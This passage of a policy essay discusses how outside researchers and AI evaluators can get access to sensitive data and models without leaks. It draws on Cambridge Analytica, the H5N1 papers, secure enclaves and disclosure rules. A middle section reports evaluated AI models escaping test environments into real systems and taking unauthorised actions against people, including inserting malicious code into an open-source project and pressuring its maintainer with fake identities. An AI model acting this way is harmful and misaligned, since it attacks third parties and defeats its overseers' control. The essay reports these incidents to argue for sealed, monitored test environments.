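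The Cambridge Analytica scandal is weaker evidence against giving accredited researchers access than it first appears. Kogan was an academic, but he got the data through a channel that Facebook had opened to makers of quizzes and games. No regulator had approved his project or checked who was paying for it. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) would have required him to disclose his funding and declare that he was independent of relevant commercial interests. He could have lied, so a system that let him analyse the data without taking a copy would have protected it better.

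Facebook restricted many of its data channels in 2018, and honest researchers lost access along with everyone else.

### The bird-flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

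The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, whether it was safe to publish two studies that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work, and the pause lasted a year.

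The board's plan required a way to give the missing details to people who needed them, such as health officials watching for the same mutations in birds. Nobody could set one up quickly, because someone would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, and laws on exports and freedom of information made this harder. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the full papers after a delay.

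The board met again in March, read revised versions and heard from both scientists. Fouchier explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. The board now supported full publication, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had designed the meeting to produce this result.

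The board was right to start cautiously, because it could publish the details later but could never withdraw them. Its reversal is also a good reason to let someone other than the author or funder decide, and to let them reconsider when they learn more. But the six dissenting votes show that experts who have read the same papers can still disagree about the danger.

### When the test itself causes harm

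Outsiders who read a developer's records can leak them. Letting outsiders run the developer's models adds the risk that they lose control of what the models do. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network. It had given them internet access and turned off the filters that usually block hacking, to measure their full abilities.

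According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

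AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reviewed that decision quickly enough. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. Some tasks also contained mistakes that led the model to treat them as unsolvable without going beyond the test.

Two days after AISI discovered the problem, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had got into real computer systems from an outside organisation's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that someone had left internet access open by mistake. Keeping outsiders away would not remove this risk, because developers have made similar errors themselves. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face from one of the company's own tests.

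Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and now asks every organisation that runs them with reduced safeguards to follow certain practices:

- Run the test in a sealed environment, with no internet access by default, and check the seal each time.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision.
- Make sure the task is possible, because a model that can't solve it may look for another way.
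- Tell the model what it may and may not do.
- Monitor the test as it runs, and stop it if the model goes outside its limits.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It then resumed most of its evaluations.

Instructions are probably the weakest of these protections. When AISI (2026) replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. AISI concludes that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. Evaluators who can't yet build such an environment shouldn't run a model like this without its safeguards, however independent they are.

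### Letting people look without letting them copy

Under the European Commission's rules for vetted researchers, the national coordinator can require a secure processing environment, where researchers can analyse data without receiving a copy. The environment's operator must then document that each researcher has a separate login, sees only the approved data and leaves a record of every visit.

The operator must also provide enough computing power for the research. Otherwise, a company could comply by giving researchers a machine too slow to use.

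The coordinator also considers encryption, staff training, confidentiality agreements, and plans for destroying the data and handling a breach, whatever method it chooses. According to Bruns's notes on Weller's lecture, applicants also have to meet international standards for information security. A large university may already meet these standards, but a small charity might struggle to afford them. Public funding for a few shared secure environments would let charities apply without building their own.

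A more ambitious method keeps each side's secrets from the other. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the non-profit OpenMined with Anthropic and AISI. Anthropic put a model into a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even its operator can't look into, and AISI added its private questions about biology. The enclave ran only code that both had approved, and issued certificates to prove it. AISI tested the model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to Anthropic. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

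Testing inside a secure enclave would be an excellent way to stop secret questions leaking into training. But Brundage and colleagues note that such trials have used only small systems that were not in commercial use, and Charnock and colleagues note that every party has to be online at the same time. Enclaves also suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigation, because an examiner who wants to follow up a strange answer may need both sides to approve new code.

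For now, the most practical way to show outsiders a company's most sensitive records is to have them visit its offices. METR's team at Anthropic works on site using company equipment, as EconoTimes reports, so a weakness in METR's own servers matters less. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions from other industries, such as document rooms, escorts, and temporary accounts that give people access to only the files they need and then expire.

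The disadvantage is that the company can watch its examiners. If it sees them open a particular engineer's messages, it may guess who has been talking to them. An outside body could keep the access records and let the company see them only when there is evidence of a leak.

### Deciding what to publish, and when

A way past a model's filters is much safer to publish once the company has fixed it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. AI evaluators could use a similar default and extend the deadline only for a stated reason. Instructions for making a biological weapon should stay secret permanently, because a software update can't fix the danger.

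A neutral reviewer, such as a security official or a judge with technical advisers, should decide what to remove. METR reports that some of Anthropic's cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, so readers have little chance of judging whether those cuts were necessary. The company would mark each passage it wants removed and name the harm that publishing it would cause, and the reviewer would accept or reject the cut within a few weeks.

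The hardest decisions would be about information that could speed up other developers. A description of a new training method could do that, and might also make AI more dangerous. An estimate of how much faster a company is working helps a rival much less.

Outsiders also need a personal reason to be careful. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, a works council member who reveals an employer's trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year. American law sets the same maximum for federal employees who disclose companies' trade secrets, including the patient representatives who advise the FDA. Such penalties should deter someone tempted to sell a document or show off to a friend, but they won't stop a foreign spy or recover a leaked document. The penalties also need an exception for reporting a serious danger to a regulator, or a company could use them to silence the people best placed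 to warn the public.

Evaluators have their own confidentiality rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename even among themselves. New staff practise answering awkward questions. METR also warns them that the names of calendar events can appear on a screen outside a meeting room.

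METR published this description in February 2026, a month before attackers stole its key, so good rules don't prevent every mistake. The rules did limit the damage, because the researcher whose server the attackers found had no access to sensitive material.

The rules also constrain public debate. METR tells its staff to base any comments about AI companies only on public information, and to avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that a company has nothing close to a certain ability. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but some of the best-informed people outside the companies have to be careful about what they say.

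### Is security a pretext?

Critics suspect that companies use security as an excuse. In the lecture that Bruns summarises, Weller recalled how platforms resisted Europe's data-access rules by claiming that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it negligently, even though the platforms regularly sold such data to customers. X, for example, charges $5,000 a month for a data service.

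In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook cited privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension and found that it did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends.

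The companies' best reply is that customers usually buy something much less revealing than what researchers want. An advertiser can pay to reach young mothers in Lyon without learning their names, while a vetted researcher might ask what each of them saw and clicked on. The company is also likely to be blamed if the data leaks, as Facebook was after Cambridge Analytica. AI developers can add that hackers do target evaluators, as METR found in May.

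This reply is strong when the data is private, but it doesn't work for X, which offered researchers much the same data it offered customers. A fair test is therefore whether a company is as strict with customers and business partners as with critics. Anthropic said in its August post that some partners have access to Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards. There may be good reasons for this, such as helping them find flaws in their own software, but Anthropic would then need a specific reason to refuse an accredited researcher who accepted the same conditions.

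Outsiders can also judge a developer's security objection by the safer arrangements it would accept. A developer that won't hand over its logs but lets researchers study them in a secure room is probably worried about security. If it also refuses the secure room, a smaller sample and a specialist chosen by the researchers, it is more likely to be worried about what they would find.

Companies should also have to say whether each thing they withhold is dangerous or only commercially sensitive, since Anthropic gives both reasons for showing some information only to evaluators.
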